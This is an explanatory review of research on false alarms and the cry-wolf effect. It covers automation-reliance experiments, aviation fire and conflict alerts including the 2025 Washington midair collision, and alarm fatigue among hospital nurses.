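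Dixon and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Frequent alarms may distract people. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may lead people to distrust the whole system, even when it is silent. Or people may watch the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alarm faster, though the slow responses are evidence against this.

Wickens and Colcombe got a different result with student pilots, whose average flying error was 245 at the lower alert threshold and 274 at the higher one. This suggests that they relied more on the alert's silence at the lower threshold. The pilots also became much better at distinguishing conflicting aircraft from harmless ones, with d′ rising from 1.89 to 3.38. The alert's own sensitivity hardly changed, and the researchers could not fully explain the improvement.

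Their evidence that compliance fell is weaker. Response times did not differ significantly overall between the two thresholds, although pilots responded about a second more slowly to the lower-threshold alert when the flying task was easy or the alert had three levels. With the ordinary two-level alert, compliance appeared higher at the lower threshold when the researchers compared response times after hits and misses. The predictive value fell only from 78% to 72%, which may have been too small a drop to produce a clear cry-wolf effect.

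These results may be compatible because lowering the threshold from one cockpit experiment to the next also cut the miss rate from 22% to 9%. The gain in reliance from fewer misses could have outweighed any loss from more false alarms. Dixon and colleagues kept misses at zero, so their experiment better isolates the effect of false alarms, but it had only eight students per group and compared a false-alarm rate of zero with one of 80%.

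Manzey and colleagues also found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. In their first experiment, every student in the three groups with the lowest base rates accepted nearly all green lights. But false alarms in those groups ranged only from about 27 to 38 per 100 containers, so this comparison is a weak test. Misses had a clearer effect. When students could check containers, they checked almost no green lights if 98% of them were correct, but about 40% if 93% were correct. Among students with the extra task, the same drop in accuracy raised checking only to about 9%.

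### Testing for complacency

The best-known laboratory evidence of complacency comes from alarms that fail to sound.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Participants noticed about a third of the malfunctions the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. When monitoring the engines was their only task, people caught nearly all of the missed malfunctions.

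This suggests that people stop monitoring a system when it performs predictably and they have other work to do. But the experiment measured how people responded to the system's misses, so it concerns reliance. It doesn't show whether people check a sounding alarm less when the false-alarm rate is low. A system with very few false alarms might seem just as predictable, but that is an inference.

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants control a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. They recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis the participants looked at. Participants who had met some wrong diagnoses in training checked more than those who hadn't, but still didn't check everything. Those who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

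A wrong diagnosis of a real fault isn't quite a false alarm, and the researchers did not compare different false-alarm rates. Still, their result suggests that trainers can keep people checking by deliberately including failures in training, without making the working system worse. Briefly warning people that the machine is imperfect may not have the same effect as letting them catch an error themselves.

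Another widely cited source on complacency is less directly relevant to alarms. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments on the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine takes over. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the machine selected actions as well as analysing information. Two alarms with the same degree of automation could have false-alarm rates of 1% and 50%, so this analysis can't show the effect of lowering the rate. It is more useful for comparing software that only flags a suspicious image with software that also orders a response.

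People can also check an alarm less over time even when its reliability doesn't change. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, had 41 students steer a simulated surveillance drone while an alarm warned of people in its photographs. To verify a warning, students had to leave the steering display. The alarm had a false-alarm rate of about 13% and a predictive value of 70%. Over 100 trials, the share of alarms that students followed without checking rose from 29% in the first quarter to 54% in the last.

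The average again combined two very different groups. By the last quarter, 16 students were following more than 90% of alarms unchecked and 15 were following fewer than 10% unchecked. The increase in unchecked responses did not hurt performance much. The average detection score fell from 102 to 99, while the steering score rose from 156 to 202. The students seem to have learned that checking wasn't worth the time it took from steering. The decline in checking is therefore hard to call complacency, though it would still leave them more exposed to a rare false alarm with severe consequences.

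People can also trust a good aid too little. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) asked 80 students to sort products as intact or faulty from the lengths of bars in a picture. Half the products were faulty. One aid classified 90% of products correctly and the other 70%, which gives false-alarm rates of 10% and 30%. The researchers made the task hard enough that the students' own accuracy would fall between those of the two aids.

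The students relied too little on the 90% aid, which they should have followed, and let the 70% aid influence them, though they should have ignored it. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their trust in the 90% aid and improved their results with it, but didn't stop them from using the 70% aid. So even with a false-alarm rate of 10%, the students on average trusted the aid too little. They had no perfect check like the Berlin heat image, only their own uncertain reading of the bars, whose accuracy they overestimated.

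### Alarms that state their own likelihood

A *likelihood alarm* indicates how likely a warning is to be true, which could reduce the need for cross-checking. A simple version has a "maybe" level between silence and the full alarm, so people can act at once on strong warnings and check weak ones when they have time.

Wickens and Colcombe report that earlier results were mixed. In a 1988 experiment by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, likelihood alarms improved people's decisions when their other task was difficult, but did not improve their performance on that task. St. John and Manes (2002) found that graded information made people more accurate in a visual search. Manzey and colleagues report that graded alarms have improved decisions significantly when people had no other information about whether an alarm was true.

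In the cockpit experiments, Wickens and Colcombe compared an ordinary alert with a three-level one. The stronger warning was either a voice announcing "conflict" or a red border around the display, and the weaker one was either a voice announcing "traffic" or an amber border. The three-level alert brought no general benefit. At the higher threshold, pilots responded to it faster than to the ordinary alert when flying was easy, but more slowly when it was hard. Their average flying error also rose from 265 to 282.

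One possible reason is that pilots had an extra category to interpret, but the strong warning was hardly more reliable than an ordinary alert. At the higher threshold, the strong warning was correct for 30 of 37 aircraft (81%), compared with 78% for the ordinary alert. At the lower threshold, both were correct about 72% of the time. The weaker warning was correct about half the time. Grading should help more when the levels separate near-certain alarms from doubtful ones and people would respond differently to them. But if the top level is almost always right, people might stop checking it, which would recreate the original problem at that level.

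### Recent experiments with imperfect detectors

Two recent studies used more realistic images. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed licensed drivers short dashcam videos and asked them to spot hazards. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard and 80% of the videos came with beeps. The beeps helped drivers locate hazards faster, by around 0.4 seconds when the beeps sounded early.

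In the second experiment, half the videos contained no hazard, which made false warnings possible. For one group of drivers, the warnings had a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a predictive value of 80%. For the other, the hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 50%, so a warning gave no information about whether a hazard was present. Neither set of warnings made drivers faster or more accurate at detecting hazards. The lower false-alarm rate made no measurable difference, and false warnings did not significantly increase the number of hazards drivers wrongly reported.

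Song and Wolfe think the drivers ignored the warnings because so many were false. That would be a stronger cry-wolf effect than in the Berlin experiment, where students who couldn't check the alarms obeyed nearly all of them at a predictive value of 70%. But the drivers could watch the road and located hazards correctly about 93% of the time, so they had little need for the warnings. The second experiment also made hazards less common, which could have changed how drivers used the beeps. Its result is good evidence that people can disregard false alarms when their own view is clear, but it may not apply to a guard with a blurred picture or a driver who is looking away.

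In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 military personnel trained to look for threats in sonar images of the sea floor. Software circled possible targets, sometimes wrongly, and the participants accepted or rejected each circle. They stayed awake for more than 24 hours and completed four search sessions of up to three hours each, using the software in three of them.

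Participants' detection accuracy with the software did not fall as they tired, but they trusted it less, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The software behaved the same way throughout, so tiredness or repeated use lowered their trust, not a change in the false-alarm rate. The researchers kept the software's error rates secret for security reasons, so the results can't be compared with those of the Berlin groups. The study shows that trust can change when performance does not, so a questionnaire about trust can't substitute for measuring what people do.

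### How far the results carry over

Most of these participants were students, and they encountered far more real events than most operators do. The lowest base rate in the Berlin experiments was 5%, compared with one in 10,000 in the earlier worked example. In the cockpit experiments, about half the aircraft were on a conflicting course. The military searchers had a more realistic task, with only five objects of the main target type in each long stretch of sea floor.

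Manzey and colleagues point out that obeying an alarm in their experiments took little more than a click, so people may have complied more readily than they would with an alarm that requires them to shut down a plant. But the experiments also treated misses and mistaken actions as equally bad, which may have made the students more willing to ignore alarms. Where a miss could kill someone, people might respond to alarms with much lower predictive values. The Berlin students could also settle any doubt by checking, whereas an operator's second source of information is often incomplete or wrong.

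Finally, errors in short sessions are frequent enough for participants to learn from them. A student in the 90% group encountered about eight false alarms in each 13-minute block and had already seen the system's error rates. If a workplace alarm has the same predictive value but sounds once a month, its operator will wait ten months on average for a false alarm.

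## Fire warnings and collision alerts in aviation

An airline pilot can expect about one cargo-fire warning in a career. Based on extinguisher discharges between 1988 and 1990, there were an estimated 88 or so such alarms per million departures, so a pilot who makes 400 departures a year would get one about every 28 years. Air traffic controllers get warnings of converging aircraft much more often, sometimes several in one evening. They do not respond to many of them, whereas pilots usually do what a fire warning requires, even though a larger share of fire warnings are false.

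### Smoke alarms in the cargo hold

The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airlines to report every in-flight fire alarm, real or false. Blake (2000) combined these reports with accident records in *Aircraft Cargo Compartment Smoke Detector Alarm Incidents on U.S.-Registered Aircraft, 1974-1999*. He counted a cargo alarm as false if the cockpit warning lit up for any reason other than a cargo fire. In the last five years studied, there were about 200 false alarms for every real one, a predictive value of about 0.5%.

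The false-alarm rate was very low, at 88 alarms per million departures, so fewer than one fire-free flight in 10,000 set off the warning. Nearly all the alarms were false because cargo fires were even rarer than false alarms. Blake found at most two real smoke or fire events in any year, and in many years he found none. In one of the two events in 1998, the smoke came from the smoke detector.

Smoke detectors of the time sensed particles, so particles other than smoke could set them off. Engineers traced some false alarms to bent connector pins or broken wires, but most reports gave no cause. Almost as many alarms occurred during climb and descent as during cruise, although aircraft spend much less time climbing and descending. Blake suggested that vibration or rapid changes in temperature and pressure might be responsible, but called this speculation.

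The 200-to-1 ratio is rough, since one more fire would have changed it considerably and nobody knows how many incidents went unreported. False alarms also greatly outnumber real ones in other data. FlightGlobal cites an FAA estimate of 100 to 200 false smoke alarms per real fire. Milke classified 91.5% of the cargo-compartment incidents in an FAA database for 2002 to 2014 as nuisance alarms or likely nuisance alarms, with separate categories for doubtful and unknown cases. The problem persists. *B747 False Fire Warning Concerns* (2026), from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, relays a captain's report of a cargo-fire warning at 35,000 feet in November 2025.

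When a cargo fire alarm sounds, the usual flight-manual procedure is to shut off ventilation, release any fire suppressant and land at the nearest suitable airport. The FAA accepted estimates that a diversion costs about $30,000 for a narrow-body aircraft and $50,000 for a wide-body one. Blake adds that a diversion can also be dangerous, for example if the airport is unfamiliar and has a shorter runway or poorer rescue services.

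Blake's charts show fewer unscheduled landings than alarms, but the remaining crews did not necessarily ignore the warning. Some alarms sounded on the ground, and others sounded when the planned destination was already the nearest suitable airport. Some crews could enter the cargo compartment and found no fire. Other alarms came during cruise from holds that nobody could enter, and the reports mentioned neither a release of suppressant nor a diversion. Blake assumed that neither had happened unless it was reported. The records therefore can't show what share of crews complied.

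### A false engine-fire message

Pilots can check an engine-fire warning more easily than one from a sealed cargo hold, because a real engine fire should also affect other instruments. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied whether pilots make such checks. Pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials, flew simulated flights during which the automation sometimes failed.

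Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulator trials on a route from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Before the flights, the pilots received a reminder that five indicators besides the crew-alerting message could help them identify an engine fire. The experimenters then triggered a false fire message on the crew-alerting display. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, yet in a questionnaire afterwards they indicated that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

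Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots often "remembered" signs that they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. A pilot who does this may believe that he cross-checked the warning, so crews' own reports are weak evidence of whether they check alarms.

The researchers also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. However, that comparison came from a later analysis of the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

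The shutdowns are good evidence of automation bias. Aviation Today suggests another reason for the pilots' behaviour: a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may suspect that he missed something before he suspects the computer is wrong. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that a low false-alarm rate caused the mistake, because the researchers didn't compare pilots exposed to different rates. Shutting down a simulated engine also has no real consequences, although the pilots presumably tried to behave as they would in the air.

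### Why crews obey

One possible reason is that each pilot encounters so few of these alarms. A pilot who hears one cargo-fire warning in 28 years can't learn from experience how often such warnings are real. She would have to hear around 200 to expect one real fire. A cry-wolf effect could still develop if she hears from colleagues about the many false alarms across the fleet.

If this is right, the false-alarm rate can affect behaviour even when it barely affects the predictive value. When the rate is low, alarms are infrequent enough that each one is still unusual, even though nearly all of them are false. Blake warned that the many false alarms could erode crews' confidence and delay their response to a real fire, but he had no measurements of response times to test this.

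Another possible reason is that crews often can't check a warning. According to FlightGlobal, they cannot verify sensor readings from remote compartments. The crews who entered accessible compartments, found no fire and flew on are the best evidence that checking matters. But being able to check is not enough by itself, because the pilots in the simulator could check and still shut down the engine.

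Crews probably obey cargo alarms mostly because ignoring a real fire can be disastrous. At least three cargo fires since Blake's study have destroyed the aircraft. If crews diverted for every alarm, there would be about 200 diversions per real fire, costing airlines $6 million to $10 million in total. By the rule that weighs a missed event against a mistaken action, diverting is worthwhile if it saves more than that per real fire, on average. If landing early saved the aircraft in one real fire out of ten, diverting would be worthwhile if the aircraft and the people on board were valued at more than $100 million. This estimate omits the added danger of landing at an unfamiliar airport, which would have to be very small for the conclusion to hold over 200 diversions.

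Crews don't have to make this calculation in the air, because landing is already the procedure in the flight manual. They comply partly because it is the procedure, so their compliance may be little evidence of how likely they think a fire is. The same reasoning is weaker for the engine-fire message, because the pilots could have checked the other instruments in seconds, and normal readings would have made a fire much less likely.

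Better detectors could spare crews some of these diversions. FlightGlobal describes a NASA device that detects carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide as well as smoke particles. In tests in the cargo bay of a Boeing 707, it gave no false alarms under conditions that set off existing sensors. Because it requires both combustion gases and particles before it sounds, it does part of the cross-checking that the crew can't do. Such tests can't establish how often the device would give false alarms over millions of flights.

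### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers use radar displays to keep aircraft at least a minimum distance apart. A *conflict alert* warns them when a computer projects that two aircraft will soon be closer than that. FAA rules require controllers to evaluate the reason for the alert without delay and take appropriate action. Unlike the manual's procedure for a cargo fire, these rules let the controller decide whether any action is needed.

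FAA managers asked for a study of air traffic control safety alerts after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 minimum-safe-altitude warnings, which alert a controller to a dangerously low aircraft. The data came from five en route centres and 17 facilities that handle aircraft near airports. They compared the timing of each alert with voice recordings to see whether and when the controller had acted.

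Controllers did not respond to many of the alerts. When they did act, they had done so before the alert 67% of the time for conflicts and 68% of the time for low aircraft. The last column of the table below adds these early responses to the unanswered alerts, assuming that each percentage applies in both settings.

| Alert | Setting | No response | No response, or response before the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
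| Conflict alert | En route | 62% | about 87% |
| Conflict alert | Near airports | 44% | about 82% |
| Safe-altitude warning | En route | 91% | about 97% |
| Safe-altitude warning | Near airports | 61% | about 88% |

These sums closely match the published estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts and 87–97% of safe-altitude warnings were unnecessary. Allendoerfer and colleagues call these *nuisance alerts*, meaning that the computer applied its rules correctly but the alert gave the controller no useful information. The category is broader than false alarms because it includes real conflicts that the controller had already noticed. A later paper, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), gives lower estimates of the unnecessary share of conflict alerts, 62% en route and 44% near airports. These are the percentages of alerts that got no response.

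None of the unanswered alerts in the 2007 study involved an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft get too close, so the lack of response is not by itself evidence of a cry-wolf effect. About a third of conflict alerts ended so quickly that either the controller must already have solved the problem or the aircraft were never going to need help. To find a cry-wolf effect, researchers need to look at true alerts separately.

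In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed radar tracks surrounding 497 alerts at five facilities and judged 47% of the alerts false. The journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), reported a false-alert rate of 45% in a sample of 495. The rate ranged from 28% to 58% across facilities, so the alerts' predictive value ranged from 72% to 42%.

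False alerts do not appear to have made controllers ignore true alerts or delay acting on them. Controllers at the centres with the most false alerts left more alerts unanswered overall, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that these included more true alerts. Nor did controllers at those centres respond more slowly. The extra unanswered alerts may have been the extra false ones, which controllers were right to leave alone.

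Wickens and colleagues explain this by noting that controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A controller who spots conflicts on the radar display doesn't depend much on the alert, so its false alarms are less likely to mislead him. The cry-wolf effect also almost disappeared among the Berlin students at predictive values like these when they could check for themselves. The evidence from student pilots, who had a second task, was more mixed.

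However, when the paths of two aircraft made their conflict hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less. They seemed to depend on the alert to notice the conflict, yet were less ready to act on it. Alerts should be most useful for these conflicts, and Wickens and colleagues suggested improving how the system handles them.

### What radar records can't show

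Controllers weren't randomly assigned to centres, so centres with more false alerts may have differed from the rest in other ways. For example, a centre with complicated crossing traffic might have both more false alerts and more vigilant controllers, and their vigilance could hide a cry-wolf effect. With only five centres to compare, researchers can't easily separate the effect of vigilance from the cry-wolf effect.

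The sample was also too small to detect a rare failure. About 270 of the 495 alerts were true. If these were split evenly, and controllers ignored 1% of true alerts at the centres with fewer false ones and 2% at the others, we would expect between one and two ignored alerts in the first group and about three in the second. That difference could easily arise by chance, but a doubled rate could matter a great deal over many thousands of alerts.

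Radar tracks record how the aircraft moved, but they don't show what the controller noticed. A controller may warn a pilot about nearby traffic without changing either aircraft's course, and a pilot may turn for an unrelated reason. Early action also makes alerts harder to classify. If a controller turns an aircraft early and the pair passes safely, the analyst has to decide whether the alert was false or the danger was real but already under control.

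Allendoerfer and colleagues advised the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, while Wickens and colleagues advised it that the alert algorithms needed no substantial change. Their findings conflict less than their advice, since controllers may respond well to true alerts and still lose time when unnecessary ones interrupt their work. Allendoerfer and colleagues also feared that frequent nuisance alerts would desensitise controllers, but the absence of errors among the unanswered alerts gives this little support.

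They proposed several remedies that don't require a higher threshold. A controller could temporarily suppress an alert, and the computer would restore it if the situation met further criteria. The display could become more conspicuous as a conflict became more urgent. Designers could set the warning time from measurements of how quickly controllers recognise and resolve a conflict, so that fewer alerts arrive too early.

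Some systems have a far worse record than those in the American studies. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) covers 11 months of conflict alerts in West African upper airspace, where 313 of 315 were false. Controllers there also had other, more accurate alerts that helped them anticipate conflicts. The conflict alerts' predictive value of 0.6% is about the same as that of the cargo-smoke alarms, but these controllers received an alert almost every day on average and could look at the aircraft on their screens. They had much more reason and opportunity to learn to disregard the conflict alerts. With only two true alerts, nobody could reliably measure whether controllers responded to true ones more slowly.

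### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). A conflict alert had activated in the control tower 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. Soper writes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) that the controller should have issued a safety alert to the crews, with an alternative course if feasible, and that this might have allowed them to avoid each other.

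The Washington Times (2026) reports that the controller told the helicopter crew to "pass behind" the jet but gave no formal alert. The same article describes the warning in the tower as one of nearly half a dozen that evening. Wilson (2026), another NTSB investigator, told the board that conflict alerts were common at the airport and that desensitisation was a concern. The system also presented every conflict in the same way, however severe.

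This accident has plausible explanations other than the cry-wolf effect. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, and his workload had risen about 90 seconds before the collision. He also expected the helicopter crew to see the jet and keep clear of it, an arrangement that had worked many times before. He may have taken the alert seriously and still thought the crew had the situation under control.

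The earlier alerts that evening may also have been correct. Helicopters routinely passed close to airliners near the airport while the helicopter pilots kept them apart by sight. An alert during such a pass could correctly identify two converging aircraft and still require no action from the controller. People who repeatedly get such alerts may come to see close passes as normal, and a lower false-alarm rate wouldn't necessarily prevent that. The NTSB instead wants the FAA to make the severity of a conflict more obvious. This would help only if the system could distinguish a planned close pass from an impending collision early enough for the controller to act.

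The crews had no better warning on board, and the NTSB lists the limits of both aircraft's traffic-awareness and collision-alerting systems among the contributing factors. Airliners carry a system that issues commands to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, but it doesn't issue them close to the ground, where a sudden descent could itself be fatal. To prevent mistaken manoeuvres at those heights, designers accepted that the system would also never command necessary ones.

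### Warnings of high ground

A crew can also fly a working aircraft into a hillside without realising it is there. Ground-proximity warning systems, which became standard on US airliners in the 1970s, alert the crew to this danger. The early versions measured the height above the ground directly below and sounded if it decreased too fast or if the aircraft was too low for that stage of the flight. Because they could not detect the terrain ahead, an aircraft passing safely over a ridge could set off a false warning, while one flying towards a steep mountain might get a true warning too late.

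In November 1983, an Avianca Boeing 747 hit high ground on its approach to Madrid, killing 181 people. Its ground-proximity system had sounded, and the captain had replied "bueno, bueno" ("all right, all right"). Spain's official investigation listed the crew's failure to follow the system's operating instructions as a contributing factor. It also found that the captain didn't know precisely where the aircraft was.

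The captain's reply fits a cry-wolf effect, but it also fits a belief that he was over safe ground. If he checked the warning against where he thought the aircraft was, he would have dismissed it. A cross-check protects people only when the second source of information is right. The Washington controller may have had a similar problem if he weighed the alert against his belief that the helicopter crew could see the jet.

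From the 1990s, manufacturers added a stored terrain map, which the system compares with the aircraft's position and path. The newer systems can warn of a mountain before the ground below begins to rise, and can avoid false alarms about a ridge that the aircraft will clear. The map makes them better at distinguishing real threats, whereas a higher threshold would only make them warn less often. They can still be wrong if the map is out of date or the position is inaccurate. The earlier warning also gives pilots more time to climb, and the map on their display lets them check the warning without relying on memory.

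## Bedside monitors in hospitals

An airline pilot may get one cargo-fire warning in a career, but a nurse with two intensive-care patients can hear nearly 200 alarms in a 12-hour shift, most of which require no treatment. Hospital staff may start to respond slowly or not at all, a form of the cry-wolf effect they call *alarm fatigue*. Researchers have found it hard to show that alarm fatigue delays responses to the alarms that matter.

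### How a monitor raises an alarm

A bedside monitor measures a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It sounds an alarm when a measurement passes a threshold, such as 130 heartbeats a minute, and stays past it for a set time, usually a few seconds. It also checks the electrocardiogram (ECG), the heart's electrical signal, for dangerous rhythms.

A badly chosen threshold can produce a huge number of alarms. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every alarm recorded for 461 adults in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate of about 130 to 135, just above the hospital's default threshold of 130. That patient's monitor gave an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. The nurse could have raised the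 threshold to 150 and switched the rhythm alarm to a silent message, but did neither.

If the delay is too short, the monitor sounds for changes that soon pass. In the hospital's cardiac unit, monitors gave 6,196 alarms for a shift in the ECG that can mean the heart is short of blood. Doctors diagnose that problem only if the shift lasts at least a minute, and only 9% of these shifts lasted that long. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. A longer delay would prevent many such alarms but also postpone every true one.

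Movement or a loose sensor can also create *artefact*, a disturbance in the signal that may look like an emergency. In one San Francisco case, six of a patient's seven ECG traces appeared to show a dangerously fast rhythm, while the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. Drew and colleagues thought the patient was probably doing something like brushing their teeth. The hospital's bedside screens usually displayed only two traces, neither of them the normal one, so a nurse who checked the screen would have seen what looked like confirmation of the alarm.

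The toothbrushing alarm was false because the monitor reported a heart problem the patient didn't have. The alarms for the patient whose heart rate was 130 to 135 beats per minute were true, but nobody needed to act on them. Researchers call both kinds *non-actionable*. A nurse deciding whether to walk to a bedside needs to know how many alarms are actionable, and that number may be far smaller than the number that are true.

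The San Francisco monitors produced 2.56 million alarms in the month, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. If a nurse with two patients spent a minute on each audible alarm, the alarms would take up about three hours of a 12-hour shift.

Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one type of slow rhythm. One patient with a weak signal in most ECG traces produced 45% of the alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, at least 79% of the other patients' alarms were too.

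The false-alarm rate per heartbeat was still tiny. Assuming 80 beats a minute, the monitors would have analysed about 230 million heartbeats and given roughly one false rhythm alarm for every 20,000 of them.

True rhythm alarms seldom required treatment either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can stop the heart from pumping properly. Only 12 of them were for episodes lasting 30 seconds or more, and under guidelines, shorter episodes don't warrant drug treatment. But the 12 longer episodes were all life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

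### Filming nurses' responses

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues tested whether nurses respond more slowly after many non-actionable alarms. They recorded 210 hours of video of 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. Half the patients were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and the other half were on a general ward.

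Up to six cameras in each room recorded the monitor, the patient, and the doors and windows. Research assistants classified the alarms and a doctor reviewed their decisions. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was true and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. The table covers the 2,445 alarms about patients' conditions and leaves out technical ones.

| Type of alarm | Intensive care | General ward |
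|---|---|---|
| False | 24% | 61% |
| True, but no action needed | 63% | 38% |
| Actionable | 13% | 1% |

In intensive care, three-quarters of the alarms were true, yet only about one in eight was actionable.

Bonafide and colleagues studied potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They measured how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in through a door or window, and counted the patient's non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours.

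| Setting | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Median response (minutes) | Time by which nurses had responded to 90% (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 18.6 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 22.5 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| General ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| General ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
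| General ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more non-actionable alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median did not rise steadily with the number of non-actionable alarms, but the slowest responses became much slower. A statistical model fitted to all the response times estimated typical responses of 2.8, 5.3 and 8.5 minutes in intensive care for the groups with the fewest, middle and most non-actionable alarms, and 7.7, 11.5 and 15.6 minutes on the ward. In both settings, the difference between the middle and highest groups could have been due to chance.

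Alarm fatigue would explain this pattern, but so would several other things. A nurse may respond slowly because she is treating someone else, and the study was too small to adjust for how busy each nurse was or how ill each child was. Slow responses could also cause the high alarm counts. If a nurse is away for half an hour, a loose sensor may set off dozens of alarms that nobody stops, and these count as earlier exposure for the next alarm, which also gets a slow response.

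The cameras may have affected the nurses too, and four of the 36 said they responded faster because of the filming. This effect would probably shorten response times generally, so it doesn't easily explain the pattern.

It is also unclear whether the share of non-actionable alarms or their number mattered. On the ward, 99% of alarms were non-actionable overall, so the groups probably differed much more in how many alarms nurses heard than in how likely each alarm was to be actionable. Nurses also had little information about an alarm when they were away from the bedside. Most alarms sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

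### The larger study

The same group then filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on a medical unit for 551 hours, which gave them enough data to adjust for several factors at once. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports 11,745 monitor alarms, of which 50 (about one in 235) were actionable, and an adjusted median response time of 10.4 minutes. Response time depended heavily on the circumstances.

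| Faster responses | Median (minutes) | Slower responses | Median (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has more than two patients | 10.6 |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse has a year or more | 8.8 |
| Child is under the complex care service | 5.3 | Child is not | 11.1 |
| Earlier alarm needed intervention | 5.5 | No earlier alarm did | 10.7 |
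| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference. Because this finding comes from a larger sample with better controls, it casts doubt on the earlier result.

Nurses also responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*. So they were usually good at guessing which alarms mattered, as the air traffic controllers seem to have been. But the study included only 50 actionable alarms, so it could easily have missed an occasional dangerous delay.

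Nurses may still have become desensitised over months or years, which wouldn't show up in a two-hour window. Desensitisation could explain why new nurses responded faster, but a simpler possible explanation is that experienced nurses are better at recognising which alarms can wait.

Direct observation supports the idea that nurses choose which alarms to answer. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports that nine observed nurses decided not to respond to 67% of the alarms they heard from outside a room. The most common reason was something reassuring about the situation, such as a medical team already being with the patient. When nurses did respond, they thought the patient needed an intervention in only 14 of 207 cases.

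The number of alarms also appears to have little effect on response times in emergency departments. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms and 132 seconds to confirm low-severity ones. The researchers' estimates imply that an extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the high-severity time and about 21 seconds to the low-severity time. Staff seem to have kept responding quickly to urgent alarms by letting others wait.

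### Deaths linked to alarms

Even rare delays in responding to alarms can be fatal. Drew and colleagues describe a death that the press publicised in 2010. The patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. According to ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, 80 of them ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) also cites a Food and Drug Administration database showing more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years.

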